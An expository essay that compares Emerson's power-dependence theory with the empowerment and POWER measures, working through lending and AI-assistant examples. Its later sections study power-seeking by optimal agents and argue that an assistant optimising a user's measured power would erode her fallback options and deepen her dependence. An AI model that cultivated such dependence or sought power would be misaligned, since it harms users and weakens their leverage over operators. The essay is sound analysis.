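# Emerson's power-dependence theory and formal measures of empowerment and POWER

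## Three definitions of power: Emerson's dependence, empowerment and POWER

The American sociologist Richard Emerson published power-dependence theory in 1962. He argued that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since built two measures of an agent's power to do things, rather than its power over somebody else. Empowerment (2005) and POWER (2019, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word) both measure how much an agent, such as a robot, a program or a person, can bring about from its current situation.

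The definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a woman runs a small import business. She used to write to suppliers in two languages, and a cousin who had trained as a lawyer checked her contracts. She now uses an AI assistant that writes in dozens of languages, drafts contracts and fills in customs forms, and she buys from countries she could not have dealt with before. Meanwhile, her second language has faded and her cousin has moved away. If the company that operates the assistant closed her account, she could not get a shipment through customs. She can do more than before, but the operator could also demand more of her. A measure of power may capture either change or both, depending on how it defines power.

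The assistant and the operator behind it are both *intermediaries* here, meaning people, firms or AI systems through which someone reaches a goal.

### Dependence, and the power that rests on it

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, began by criticizing studies that ranked the members of a community by power. A person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so calling them powerful is empty unless we specify over whom. Emerson therefore treated power as a property of a relation between two actors, each a person or a group, and doubted that "generalized power" meant anything when taken literally.

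Actor A depends on actor B when B can help or hinder A in getting something A wants. This *dependence* increases with how much A wants the goals that B mediates (A's *motivational investment*) and decreases with the *availability* of those goals to A outside the relation. Emerson used "goals" broadly enough to include rewards that people obtain without consciously seeking them, and he took into account how difficult or expensive the alternatives were. An employee who could take a similar job nearby depends less on the present employer than one whose only other offer is far away.

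Power then has its own definition. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Emerson's premise joins the two ideas in a pair of equations, one for each direction of the relation:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

The top line means that A's power over B equals, and is based on, B's dependence on A. This quantity is called *dependence-based power* here to distinguish it from the AI measures.

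The word "potentially" matters because Emerson held that power exists even when it is not being used. It becomes visible only when the stronger party makes a demand that the weaker would rather refuse. An operator that has never raised its prices may have as much power over the importer as one that raises them every spring. Emerson also did not limit this power to the business that brought the parties together. In his example, someone depends on another person for love and respect, and that person might use the dependence to draw them into crime. Similarly, the importer's operator could use her need for customs forms to obtain her customer data.

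Dependence is usually mutual. The operator wants the importer's subscription, but it has many other subscribers, so it depends on her only slightly. Subtracting one party's power from the other's gives what Emerson called a *power advantage*. Two people who badly need each other can each extract a great deal from the other even when the power advantage is zero, and Emerson insisted that balance leaves this mutual control in place.

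Events outside a pair can also shift the power within it. Emerson imagined two children who are each other's only playmate, until a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The original two still treat each other as before, but one now has another playmate, and Emerson predicted that this child would slowly come to dominate the other. The cousin's departure similarly strengthens the operator's position over the importer without the operator doing anything. Much of the rest of Emerson's paper concerns the "balancing operations" by which such inequalities tend to shrink.

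Emerson wrote that dependence is "directly proportional" to investment and "inversely proportional" to availability, but he did not specify a formula for combining them. In the sentence before the definition, he called the precise form of the joint function an empirical question and said that his proposition could specify only the directions. The formula "investment divided by availability" is a later shorthand. For an illustrative table of a five-member group, he simply assigned hypothetical dependence scores from 1 to 5. A 1972 restatement, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Social exchange theory*, also uses the phrase "joint function" and gives only directions. His evidence was directional too. He reported from two experiments that conformity to a group rose with members' investment in it and fell with their acceptance in other groups.

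So the theory alone implies that the importer's dependence rose when her cousin left, but not by how much. If she comes to value foreign trade more while a rival assistant becomes available, the first change raises her dependence and the second lowers it, and the theory doesn't determine the net effect.

Economists who tried to restate Emerson's idea in terms of payoffs also needed a baseline against which to measure power over a person. *Power Definition Paradox* proposes the reference point "where would you be without me". For the importer, that would be her business on the day after the operator closed her account. This is a natural baseline, but the paper finds that comparing payoffs with it still cannot identify power over someone.

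### Empowerment: options in bits

People seem to value being prepared even when they have no particular task in mind. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even without a bottle in view. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had earlier proposed a way to measure this preparedness in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that would cover cases such as sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account, all of which give an agent more options, instead of a new utility function for each case.

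They took the quantity from the mathematical theory of communication. In that theory, a *channel* is a rule that gives the probability of each received signal for every signal that someone might send. In empowerment, the sent signal is the agent's action A, and the received signal is S′, what the agent's own sensors register afterwards. The world acts as the channel between them. If the agent observes the same thing whatever it does, the channel carries no information.

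*Mutual information*, written I(A;S′), is the average amount that an observer learns about the action by looking at the outcome. In symbols,

I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

where H(S′) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is before one knows the action, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once one does know it. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty that a fair coin toss resolves.

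Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing sends no information, however good the wire. To find out what it *could* send, one tries every possible probability distribution p(a) over its actions and keeps the best result. This maximum is the *channel capacity*, and it is the definition of empowerment:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

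If an agent can see a lamp and its switch always works, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, it is 0. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch setting one time in ten, at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain once the action is known, so empowerment drops to about 0.53 bits. Both outcomes are still possible, but the agent has less control over which one it gets.

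In a deterministic world, where every action has exactly one outcome, the formula becomes a matter of counting. Knowing the action then settles the outcome, so H(S′|A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by spreading its choices evenly over the outcomes within its reach. With N distinct outcomes the entropy is then log₂ N, so

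empowerment = log₂ N

Two actions with the same result count once. Eight distinct outcomes make 3 bits, and each doubling adds one more.

The same definition covers longer plans if A stands for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the observation at the end. In the maze that Klyubin and his co-workers first used as an illustration, the agent can step in four directions or stay put, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions. On a grid without walls, these sequences lead to only 61 different cells, so five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. It is lower near a wall or in a dead end.

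Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. A supplier in Vietnam therefore counts towards the importer's empowerment even though she will never write to them. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish this potential from *effective empowerment*, the information that an agent's actions carry under the policy it follows.

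For control to count toward empowerment, the agent must also be able to perceive its effects. In the 2005 paper's example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly.

Empowerment also does not depend on what the agent wants. A choice among a thousand distinguishable invoice layouts gives almost ten bits of empowerment, while a choice between solvency and bankruptcy gives one. Salge and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that an agent maximising its empowerment will not seek out a goal set by somebody else if the goal lies in a state with few options. Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states, empowerment sets a lower bound on an agent's ability to adapt to a new task, provided that the possible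 rewards favour no direction over any other. If the rewards do favour some directions, a highly empowered state may not help at all. In worlds with continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while its benefit for a given reward stays arbitrarily small. People's wants are seldom spread evenly, so these negative results are the relevant ones when the agent is a person.

### POWER: the average of the best one could do

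Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, started from a different intuition, that power is the ability to achieve goals in general. They used the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice in AI. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a full description of its situation, and takes an action that determines the next state, or the chances of various next states. A *reward function* R assigns a number to every state and so represents one possible goal. A *discount* γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of an immediate one. The *optimal value* V*(s) is the largest discounted total of rewards that the agent can collect starting from state s.

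Optimal value belongs to one goal. To get from there to goals in general, Turner and colleagues averaged it over a whole distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The 2019 version subtracts the mean reward instead, which is equivalent when every state's reward follows the same distribution. The factor in front rescales the discounted total to a per-step figure, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give a POWER between 0 and 1. The averaging over goals must come last, after drawing each goal, letting the agent do its best for that goal and recording the result. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the work, describes this as judging a state from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function.

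The simplest case can be worked out in full. Suppose that the agent in state s chooses once among k outcomes and stays with its choice for ever. Let M be the largest of the k rewards. An optimal agent picks the outcome with reward M and collects it at every later step, so

V*(s) = R(s) + γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = R(s) + γM/(1−γ)

Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ leaves only M. POWER is therefore the average of M over the possible reward functions, and it does not depend on the discount γ.

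Now draw each of the k rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. M lies below some number x only if all k rewards do, which happens with probability xᵏ, so M exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ. The average of M is the area under that curve from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/(k+1), and therefore

POWER = k/(k+1)

POWER is 1/2 when the agent has one unavoidable outcome, 2/3 when it can choose between two outcomes and 3/4 when it can choose among three. In the three-outcome example in Turner's post, the agent can eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend. An agent with no choice scores 1/2 rather than zero because 1/2 is the average value of a randomly drawn reward.

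In this toy case POWER and empowerment always agree on which of two situations is better, because k/(k+1) and log₂ k both increase with k. They increase at different rates, so going from 10 outcomes to 20 adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER only from about 0.91 to 0.95. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner conjectures that the link holds more widely, with some function of empowerment setting a lower bound on POWER in deterministic worlds that have a state the agent can never leave.

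Empowerment and POWER treat delay differently. Suppose that the agent must wait one step before it can choose among three lasting outcomes. One-step empowerment is then zero, since only one thing can happen next, and two-step empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, so empowerment depends on the horizon n that the analyst picks. POWER discounts the delay smoothly. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.725, slightly under the 0.75 of an agent that can choose at once. Turner and colleagues regard the arbitrary horizon as a defect of empowerment, and they give an example in which no horizon helps. Two states lead to equally many places at every step, so their empowerment is always equal, but only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently. POWER generally ranks that state higher. Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be repaired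 by measuring influence over whole paths instead of end points, so this difference is more a matter of convention than a deep one.

A more serious worry about applying POWER to people is that it assumes optimal behaviour. Some sequence of actions would lead the reader to buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues offer a second version that replaces optimal behaviour with the best policy the agent knows of. In their example there are five lasting outcomes, but two of them can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows everything except those two actions scores 3/4, and one that knows everything scores 5/6. This version suits the importer better, because an assistant that told her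 which customs form to file would raise her score even though it changed only what she knows.

POWER could take account of what she wants through the distribution of reward functions, but analysts usually choose a neutral distribution that treats all states alike. If an analyst put all the weight on her actual goal, POWER would measure how well she could achieve it, and extra options that she did not care about would add nothing. Between these extremes, the score depends on which distribution the analyst chooses.

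Turner has since come to reject how the AI safety field used this work. In a May 2023 note at the top of the post, he writes that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of reward functions' role in training. His criticism concerns predictions about how trained AI systems will behave. The comparison with Emerson uses the arithmetic of POWER only to describe someone's position, so the criticism does not affect it.

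### Where the intermediary goes

High POWER for one agent does not imply high or low POWER for others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that, on this definition, agents have more power when they are better placed to achieve their goals, and we cannot assume from the outset that an AI system's success would disempower people. Turner and colleagues likewise wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

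The same omission applies to the importer and her operator. Both AI measures treat the intermediary as part of the environment. In empowerment it is part of the channel between action and observation, and in POWER it is part of the rules that move the agent from state to state. A contract in Vietnamese therefore counts the same whether she drafts it herself or the assistant does. An analyst could add some chance of refusal to the model, and both scores would generally fall, as empowerment did with the faulty lamp. Emerson's theory is about what the operator can demand for changing its mind, but both scores would fall by the same amount whether the operator refused on purpose to get something in return or the assistant crashed at random.

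So as long as the assistant works, the importer's new markets raise her empowerment and her POWER, and losing her second language and her cousin doesn't necessarily lower either measure. But in Emerson's terms, those losses make her more dependent on the operator, which gives the operator more power over her.

| Measure | What it attaches to | Does it use the person's actual wants? | Does it register who supplies an option? |
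|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence-based power (Emerson) | A relation between two particular parties | Yes, as motivational investment | Yes: only routes outside the relation count as availability |
| Empowerment | One agent's situation: its actions, its sensors and its current state | No, every distinguishable outcome counts alike | No |
| POWER | One agent's state, given a discount and a distribution of reward functions | Only if the analyst builds them into the distribution | No |

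## A borrower and a lender measured in all three ways

Emerson illustrated dependence with a home builder who needs a loan. He gave no numbers, but we can compare his idea with empowerment and POWER by inventing a few.

Suppose a loan would let the builder build any one of four houses, and without a loan he can only stay put. The town has a single lender, which always agrees to lend, and the builder's choice is final. He can reach any of five outcomes with certainty, the four houses and staying put, so his empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the analyst again draws rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the k/(k+1) formula gives the builder a POWER of 5/6, or 0.83.

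Now a second lender opens and offers the same terms. The builder has more actions, since he can finance each house in two ways, but he still has only five outcomes, so his empowerment is still 2.32 bits and his POWER is still 0.83. In Emerson's theory, however, the builder depends less on the first lender because he can now borrow elsewhere, so that lender has less power over him.

The difference appears in the AI measures only when the first lender refuses. A builder with no other lender can then only stay where he is, so he has 0 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 1/2. If there is a second lender, he can borrow there instead and keeps his 2.32 bits of empowerment and his POWER of 0.83. *Fallback power* here means a person's measured power once the intermediary has withdrawn. The second lender adds nothing to the builder's measured power, but it raises his fallback power from the minimum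 to the maximum that this example allows. To see this, an analyst has to calculate each score twice, once with the first lender and once without.

Equal terms matter because Emerson counted the cost of an alternative as part of its availability. If the second lender charged twice the interest, the builder's dependence on the first would fall by less. His empowerment would still be 2.32 bits both before and after a refusal, as long as the outcome was described only in terms of the house.

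### When a duplicate route counts

The modeller chooses that last condition, and the choice changes the result. Suppose the description also records who lent the money, perhaps because the builder sees the lender's name on every monthly statement. There are now eight combinations of house and lender, plus staying put, which makes nine outcomes and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The second lender adds 0.85 bits, even though it makes no new house possible.

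Neither description is wrong. A builder has reason to care which bank it borrows from if it expects to deal with that bank for thirty years, but hardly any if the bank will sell the loan to a third party next week.

With POWER, the analyst can make this decision both in defining the states and in assigning the rewards. If the state records the lender and all nine end states receive independent rewards, POWER rises to 9/10. If the state records the lender but a house gets the same reward whoever financed it, the best of the nine rewards is the best of only five different numbers, and POWER returns to 0.83. Empowerment has no rewards to adjust, so both routes count in full once the builder can tell the lenders apart.

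Recording the lender does not turn the two scores into measures of dependence, even though they now rise when a competitor arrives. In another town, a single lender finances eight house designs, which also makes nine outcomes, but one refusal leaves the borrower able only to stay put.

| Builder's situation | Outcomes | Empowerment | POWER | Empowerment after the first lender refuses | POWER after the first lender refuses |
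|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lender, four houses | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Two lenders, four houses, lender not recorded | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| Two lenders, four houses, lender recorded and independently rewarded | 9 | 3.17 bits | 0.90 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| One lender, eight houses | 9 | 3.17 bits | 0.90 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

The bottom two rows have identical scores before the refusal, although Emerson's theory would put these builders in very different positions.

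A duplicate route can also raise the scores by reducing risk. Suppose that each lender independently turns down one application in ten, and that the builder learns the answers before choosing a house. With one lender, his empowerment averages 0.9 × 2.32, or 2.09 bits. With two, both refuse only one time in a hundred, and the average is 2.30 bits. Average POWER rises from 0.80 to 0.83. The second lender now has a measurable value as insurance, but that value depends on how often lenders actually refuse. If the builder always gives in to the first lender's demands, that lender never needs to turn him down. Its recorded refusal rate is then zero, so the second lender appears to have no value as insurance, even though the first may have a great deal of power over the builder.

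### Four balancing operations, and a way to live with imbalance

Emerson thought that one-sided relations were unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party then looks for relief. Each side's dependence has two components, investment and availability, so exactly four changes can move an unequal relation towards balance. The builder can want the loan less or find money elsewhere, and the lender can come to want the builder's business more or lose its other customers. Emerson gave each change a social interpretation, and the changes affect the builder's dependence and his empowerment differently.

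*Motivational withdrawal* means that the builder stops wanting a house so much. His dependence falls, and so does the lender's power over him. His empowerment stays at 2.32 bits, and his POWER with a neutral distribution of rewards stays at 0.83, because the houses are still possible whether he wants them or not. If an analyst builds his wants into POWER, however, it falls even though the lender has less power over him. If staying put is worth nothing and the reward of each house can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of the four houses is worth 0.8 on average. If the builder's interest then halves, so that the rewards run only from 0 to 1/2, POWER drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

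In his example of the two playmates, Emerson expected the weaker child to lose interest in playing together if circumstances blocked the other three operations. He linked this withdrawal to the lowered aspirations of people in low castes. A fall in dependence can therefore be a sign of resignation, but someone who measured only dependence would record it as an improvement.

The second lender is an example of cultivating alternatives. Emerson illustrated this operation by returning to the loan agent and imagining many builders who could borrow only from it, which makes it a monopoly. He expected such a community to be ready to welcome new agencies. He also saw the same pattern in the extended families of the Hopi, where, by the anthropologist Dorothy Eggan's account, a child's dependence spreads across many "mothers". Cultivating alternatives lowers the builder's dependence on the original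 lender and raises his fallback power. His empowerment doesn't change unless the new lender finances something different or the description records which lender he used.

The builder can also try to make the lender value the relation more, usually by *giving status*, which for Emerson included everything from prestige to money. Emerson noted that the giver gives up little by granting prestige, while many recipients prize it. The builder might name a street after the bank's founder. He still needs the loan as badly as before, so the bank can overcome as much of his resistance, but he can now overcome some of the bank's, and the bank's power advantage shrinks. His empowerment changes only if he uses this new influence to widen his choices. If he persuades the bank to finance a fifth design, he has six outcomes and 2.58 bits of empowerment.

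In a *coalition*, the builders negotiate as one, and the lender can no longer turn from one customer to another. The lender now needs the group, though each builder still needs the loan. Emerson read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for such a coalition. A builder's empowerment may fall, because a group that acts as one has to bind its members, and Emerson traced group norms to such demands. If the association allows its members only two of the four designs, each builder is left with three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, in return for a stronger position against the bank. Lenders can combine as well. If the two banks agree to refuse the same people, the builder in effect faces a single lender again, though his empowerment remains 2.32 bits until they refuse him.

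Emerson distinguished all of this from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Suppose the bank demands to inspect the builder's private accounts. He resents it at first, then comes to regard it as normal business practice. His need for the loan, his alternatives and his possible houses have not changed, so neither have his dependence, his empowerment and his POWER (with neutral rewards). He is just as exposed to the next demand, although an observer who counted complaints would conclude that the problem had gone away.

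The calculations above hold the builder's wants fixed while the number of lenders changes. Emerson warned in a footnote that investment and availability also shape each other over time. A group may consider something important today because it was scarce earlier. He asked whether people value a baseball pitcher above a center fielder because the pitcher matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. If credit works the same way, people in a town that has had one lender for a generation may have come to value loans more. A new bank would then lower their dependence immediately by adding an alternative, and again years later as they came to value loans less.

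### Do alternatives predict the use of power?

Emerson's 1962 account of his evidence was brief and gave no sample sizes or effect sizes. Besides the two directional findings on conformity, he listed four other results from his experiments. In groups with a changing membership, conformity was high among members of both the highest and the lowest status. Highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too. Weak members formed coalitions to control strong ones, and within a coalition the less dependent partner received the larger reward. Emerson explained the finding about valued members by arguing that the group gives them special status to keep them from leaving, and gains power over them by doing so. This finding is the most informative, since popular people with other groups to join might be expected to conform less.

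Later experiments separated the structure of a network from the personalities in it. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews this work, including a 1978 experiment by Karen Cook and Emerson. All participants had the same number of possible trading partners, so counting alternatives could not distinguish them. Cook and Emerson instead varied the value of the trades. In the balanced network, every relation was equally valuable. In the unbalanced network, trades with the person in the central position were worth more than trades among the others, so the others had poorer alternatives to dealing with that person.

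As trading went on, the gap between the central person's earnings and everyone else's became very small in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one. This supports Emerson's decision to include the cost of alternatives in his definition. It also suggests that the number of lenders in the builder's town would be a poor guide to his position if all but one offered bad terms.

In 1983 Cook, Emerson and two colleagues used a network of five positions and a procedure that became standard. The experimenters assign people to positions at random, and connected pairs exchange offers over how to divide a fixed sum until they agree or run out of time. A pair that fails to agree earns nothing. Each person can complete only one trade per round, so a deal with one partner excludes the others. The team also restricted what participants knew, so that a preference for equal shares would not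 distort the bargaining. Lawler and Yoon (1995), in *Structural Power and Emotional Processes in Negotiation*, cite the study among those in which the effects of position did not depend on people knowing what power it gave them. Emerson had likewise expected the imbalance between his playmates to take effect even if neither understood why.

There is also experimental support for coalitions. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Cook and Mary Gillmore let two weak parties unite against a stronger one. The weak parties united more often in more unequal networks, and the coalition and the strong party then divided the profits almost equally.

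These studies cover only part of the theory. Lawler and Yoon explain that research on exchange networks mostly varies people's alternatives and assumes that everyone values what is being exchanged equally, so it covers availability much more than motivational investment. The bargaining is also unusually formal. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use power less when they give favors without an agreed return than when they negotiate binding deals, and its experiment supported that reasoning but only some of the specific predictions. Lawler and Yoon also argue that partners who repeatedly reach satisfactory agreements become attached to the relation itself and may stay even when someone else offers as much or more, so a builder may keep borrowing from his bank even when another bank offers better terms.

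### How much is a second lender worth?

In 1992, Cook and Toshio Yamagishi published a version of Emerson's theory that yields exact numbers. They defined a party's dependence as what it earns in the relation minus the most it could earn elsewhere, and predicted that two partners would agree on terms that make them equally dependent on each other. *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks* (Bonacich 2011) applies this solution to small networks in which every trade is worth 24 points.

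The same rule can show how much the builder gains from having a second lender. In this example, Ana and Ben are builders, and North and South are banks. Ana can borrow from either bank, but Ben can borrow only from South. Each round, each bank makes one loan and each builder takes one. Each loan creates 24 points for the borrower and lender to divide. Ana borrows from North and keeps x points, leaving North with 24 − x. The chain of possible loans, North–Ana–South–Ben, is symmetric, so South also keeps x points in its deal with Ben.

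To win South over, Ana would have to offer it the x points that it already earns, which would leave her with 24 − x. Her dependence on North is therefore x − (24 − x), or 2x − 24. North has no other possible customer, so its dependence on Ana is everything it earns from her, 24 − x. Setting the two equal gives

2x − 24 = 24 − x, so x = 16

Ana keeps 16 points and Ben keeps 8. If each loan makes the same four houses possible, both builders have 2.32 bits of empowerment, and the whole difference between their shares comes from the second bank that Ana could borrow from but doesn't. Without Ben, the two banks would compete for Ana alone, and the same rule would give her all 24 points. Researchers call that a *strong-power* network, because its structure lets one party take far more than the others. The four-party chain is a *weak-power* network, where the advantage is milder.

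The most serious empirical criticism of the theory is that its precise predictions fail. Yamagishi and Cook found in 1993 that people in strong positions earned more than people in weak ones, as predicted. But when David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, the Cook and Yamagishi version came ninth, according to Neuhofer and colleagues. The model that came first combines an index of network position with each party's resistance to a poor offer. Willer had helped to develop it, as part of a school of research that began as a critique of power-dependence theory.

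An earlier survey, *Exchange Networks* (2003), derived predictions for all 142,660 networks with up to nine positions, using simplified versions of power-dependence theory and of exchange-resistance theory, a competitor from Willer's school. The two theories classified all but 301 networks (about 0.2%) in the same way, as equal, weak or strong in power. This agreement doesn't prove that either theory is right, but it suggests that power-dependence theory's poor ranking counts mainly against its predictions of the exact division of points, and much less against Emerson's original claim about who gains from having alternatives.

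The survey also found that researchers had studied only 51 of these networks. Of those, 43% were strong-power networks, compared with 4% of the whole population, so laboratory results may make network position look more decisive than it usually is. The experiments give good reason to believe that a second lender on comparable terms improves the builder's bargaining position, but the prediction that Ana has an 8-point advantage over Ben is much less secure.

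## An assistant that replaces a person's other tools: a worked calculation

In the lending example, a second bank raised the builder's fallback power without changing his measured power. An AI assistant could instead increase what a person can do while it works and reduce what she can do once it stops. To show how, we can simplify the importer's position to a count of outcomes, using numbers invented for illustration.

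Suppose she has to decide where to buy her stock for the next several years, and the decision is final.

- **Situation 0: her own tools.** With her two languages and her cousin's help, she can buy from any of three countries, one of which is Portugal, or stop importing. That makes 4 outcomes.
- **Situation 1: an assistant added.** She keeps her own tools and takes on an assistant. She can now buy from any of 15 countries or stop importing, which makes 16 outcomes. The original 4 remain within reach if the assistant stops.
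- **Situation 2: her own tools replaced.** The assistant now opens 31 countries, including all the earlier ones, so she has 32 outcomes. Her own tools have gone. If the assistant stops, she can only stop importing, which leaves 1 outcome.

Every choice leads to its outcome with certainty, so the formulas from the lending example apply. With k outcomes, empowerment is log₂ k and POWER with neutral rewards is k/(k+1). In this reference, the *withdrawal gap* is a person's measured power with the intermediary's help minus her fallback power.

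| Situation | Outcomes with / without the assistant | Empowerment with / without | POWER with / without | Withdrawal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: own tools | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 bits | 0.800 / 0.800 | 0 bits; 0 |
| 1: assistant added | 16 / 4 | 4 / 2 bits | 0.941 / 0.800 | 2 bits; 0.141 |
| 2: own tools replaced | 32 / 1 | 5 / 0 bits | 0.970 / 0.500 | 5 bits; 0.470 |

With the assistant working, the person scores highest on both measures in situation 2, but her fallback power is lowest there. Moving from situation 1 to situation 2 raises her empowerment by 1 bit and lowers her fallback empowerment by 2 bits. For POWER, the loss is about ten times the gain (0.300 against 0.029). So an assistant can raise a person's measured power while leaving her with much more to lose if it stops.

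The two measures agree here partly because every action has its intended outcome. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes with a state from which it can aim at three but sometimes lands on the wrong one. The first state gives more empowerment, but the second gives a better average return over randomly drawn rewards, which is close to what POWER measures. An assistant that opened more countries but sometimes sent an order to the wrong one could therefore raise one score and lower the other.

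### Why replacing the old tools might add options

It would be strange for the importer to end up in situation 2 if she could have all 32 outcomes and keep her own tools, but there are realistic reasons why she might have to choose between them.

One is money. Suppose she has €500 a month for help of every kind. Her own tools cost €100, which pays for language lessons and her cousin's time. Each €100 she spends on the assistant doubles the number of outcomes it makes possible, because more expensive subscriptions cover more languages and legal systems. If she keeps her own tools, the remaining €400 gives her 2⁴, or 16, outcomes. If she drops them, the full €500 gives her 2⁵, or 32. While the assistant works, her own tools add nothing to either score, because it can reach every outcome they can.

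Klyubin and colleagues described a similar effect in evolution. If sensors use up resources and an animal with eyes lives in complete darkness, selection for higher empowerment favours losing the eyes. They would be useful again if the light came back, but an empowerment score computed in the dark doesn't include that possible benefit.

Her records are another reason. The assistant may become more useful once she has moved her supplier files, price histories and letters into its own format, which her old spreadsheet cannot open. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to companies that keep long records of their dealings with a customer. They argue that a company gains power when the customer cannot reconstruct that shared history without the AI system, and that the imbalance exists even if a benevolent company never exploits it.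 The paper is conceptual and does not test its propositions, one of which is that the wider harms to markets and society will be smaller where the law enforces data portability. Portability would let the importer take her files to a competitor.

She may also lose skills without deciding to give them up. If she can approve a letter in Portuguese in the time it once took her to write the first line, she will send more letters but write fewer of them herself. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), an interview study of young adults, participants linked dependence on chatbots to delegating tasks, and described a sense that abilities and confidence were declining. Some were describing other people they considered dependent. These impressions are weaker evidence than a test of skill would be. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of conversations with AI assistants, found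 assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. Someone who uses an assistant this way gets little practice at putting things into their own words.

These losses take different amounts of time to reverse. She could start paying her cousin again within a day, but recovering a language might take a year. Her fallback power could therefore be 0 bits on the morning after a withdrawal and 2 bits again twelve months later. Anyone who reports a single figure has to say how long after the withdrawal it applies.

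### Why the objective gives up the fallback

Situation 2 can come about without anyone wanting the importer to be dependent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the general mechanism using the example of a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment may implicitly treat everything else as worthless, so an agent pursuing it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. In situation 2, the objective leaves out fallback power.

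The argument takes only a few lines. For every situation that the assistant could bring about, let h be the person's measured power with its help and f her fallback power. Suppose the objective scores only h:

score = g(h), where g is any increasing function

Now compare two situations, x and y.

1. If h(x) = h(y), both get the same score, whatever f(x) and f(y) are. The objective is indifferent to fallback power.
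2. If h(y) is greater than h(x) by any amount, however small, y gets the higher score, again whatever f(x) and f(y) are.

An assistant that maximises this score will therefore choose y over x whenever it can bring about either, because the comparison doesn't include f. The objective would still favour replacing the importer's tools if doing so gave her only 17 outcomes instead of 32, one more than the 16 in situation 1. Her empowerment with help would rise by 0.09 bits and her POWER by 0.003, while her fallback power would fall to the minimum.

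This proves that the assistant would give up the importer's own tools if it had to choose, but not that it will have to. If those tools were free and didn't interfere with anything, removing them wouldn't raise the assistant's score. If they made the assistant more useful, perhaps because the importer could catch its mistranslations and safely order from more places, maximizing the objective would mean keeping them. The conflict comes from the shared budget, because every euro she spends on duplicate tools is a euro less for raising h. The score is therefore highest when she spends nothing on them.

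The same property affects which tools an agent picks up. In an experiment by Ji and colleagues, a simulated agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top opens areas it could not otherwise enter. An agent that maximises empowerment fetches the key and carries it to the middle of the room beyond, where it has the greatest number of distinguishable courses of action. The agent would behave the same way if a landlord had lent it the key and could ask for it back, unless its model of the world included that possibility.

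Allowing for failures would give fallback power some weight. If the assistant were unavailable for a known share of the time, average empowerment would be higher in situation 1 only if that share exceeded a third, and average POWER only if it exceeded about 9%. Banning any change to the importer's tools would be a clumsy alternative. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent built to prevent change will also resist changes that other people make, which here would include the importer's own decision to drop a tool.

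### What the person actually wants

So far every outcome has counted equally, but in Emerson's theory dependence concerns a person's goals. Suppose the importer wants to buy from Portugal, which she could already do with her own tools. In situation 1 she does not depend on the assistant for this if her own route costs about the same, but in situation 2 she does. If she wants to buy from Vietnam instead, which only the assistant makes possible, she depends on it in both situations.

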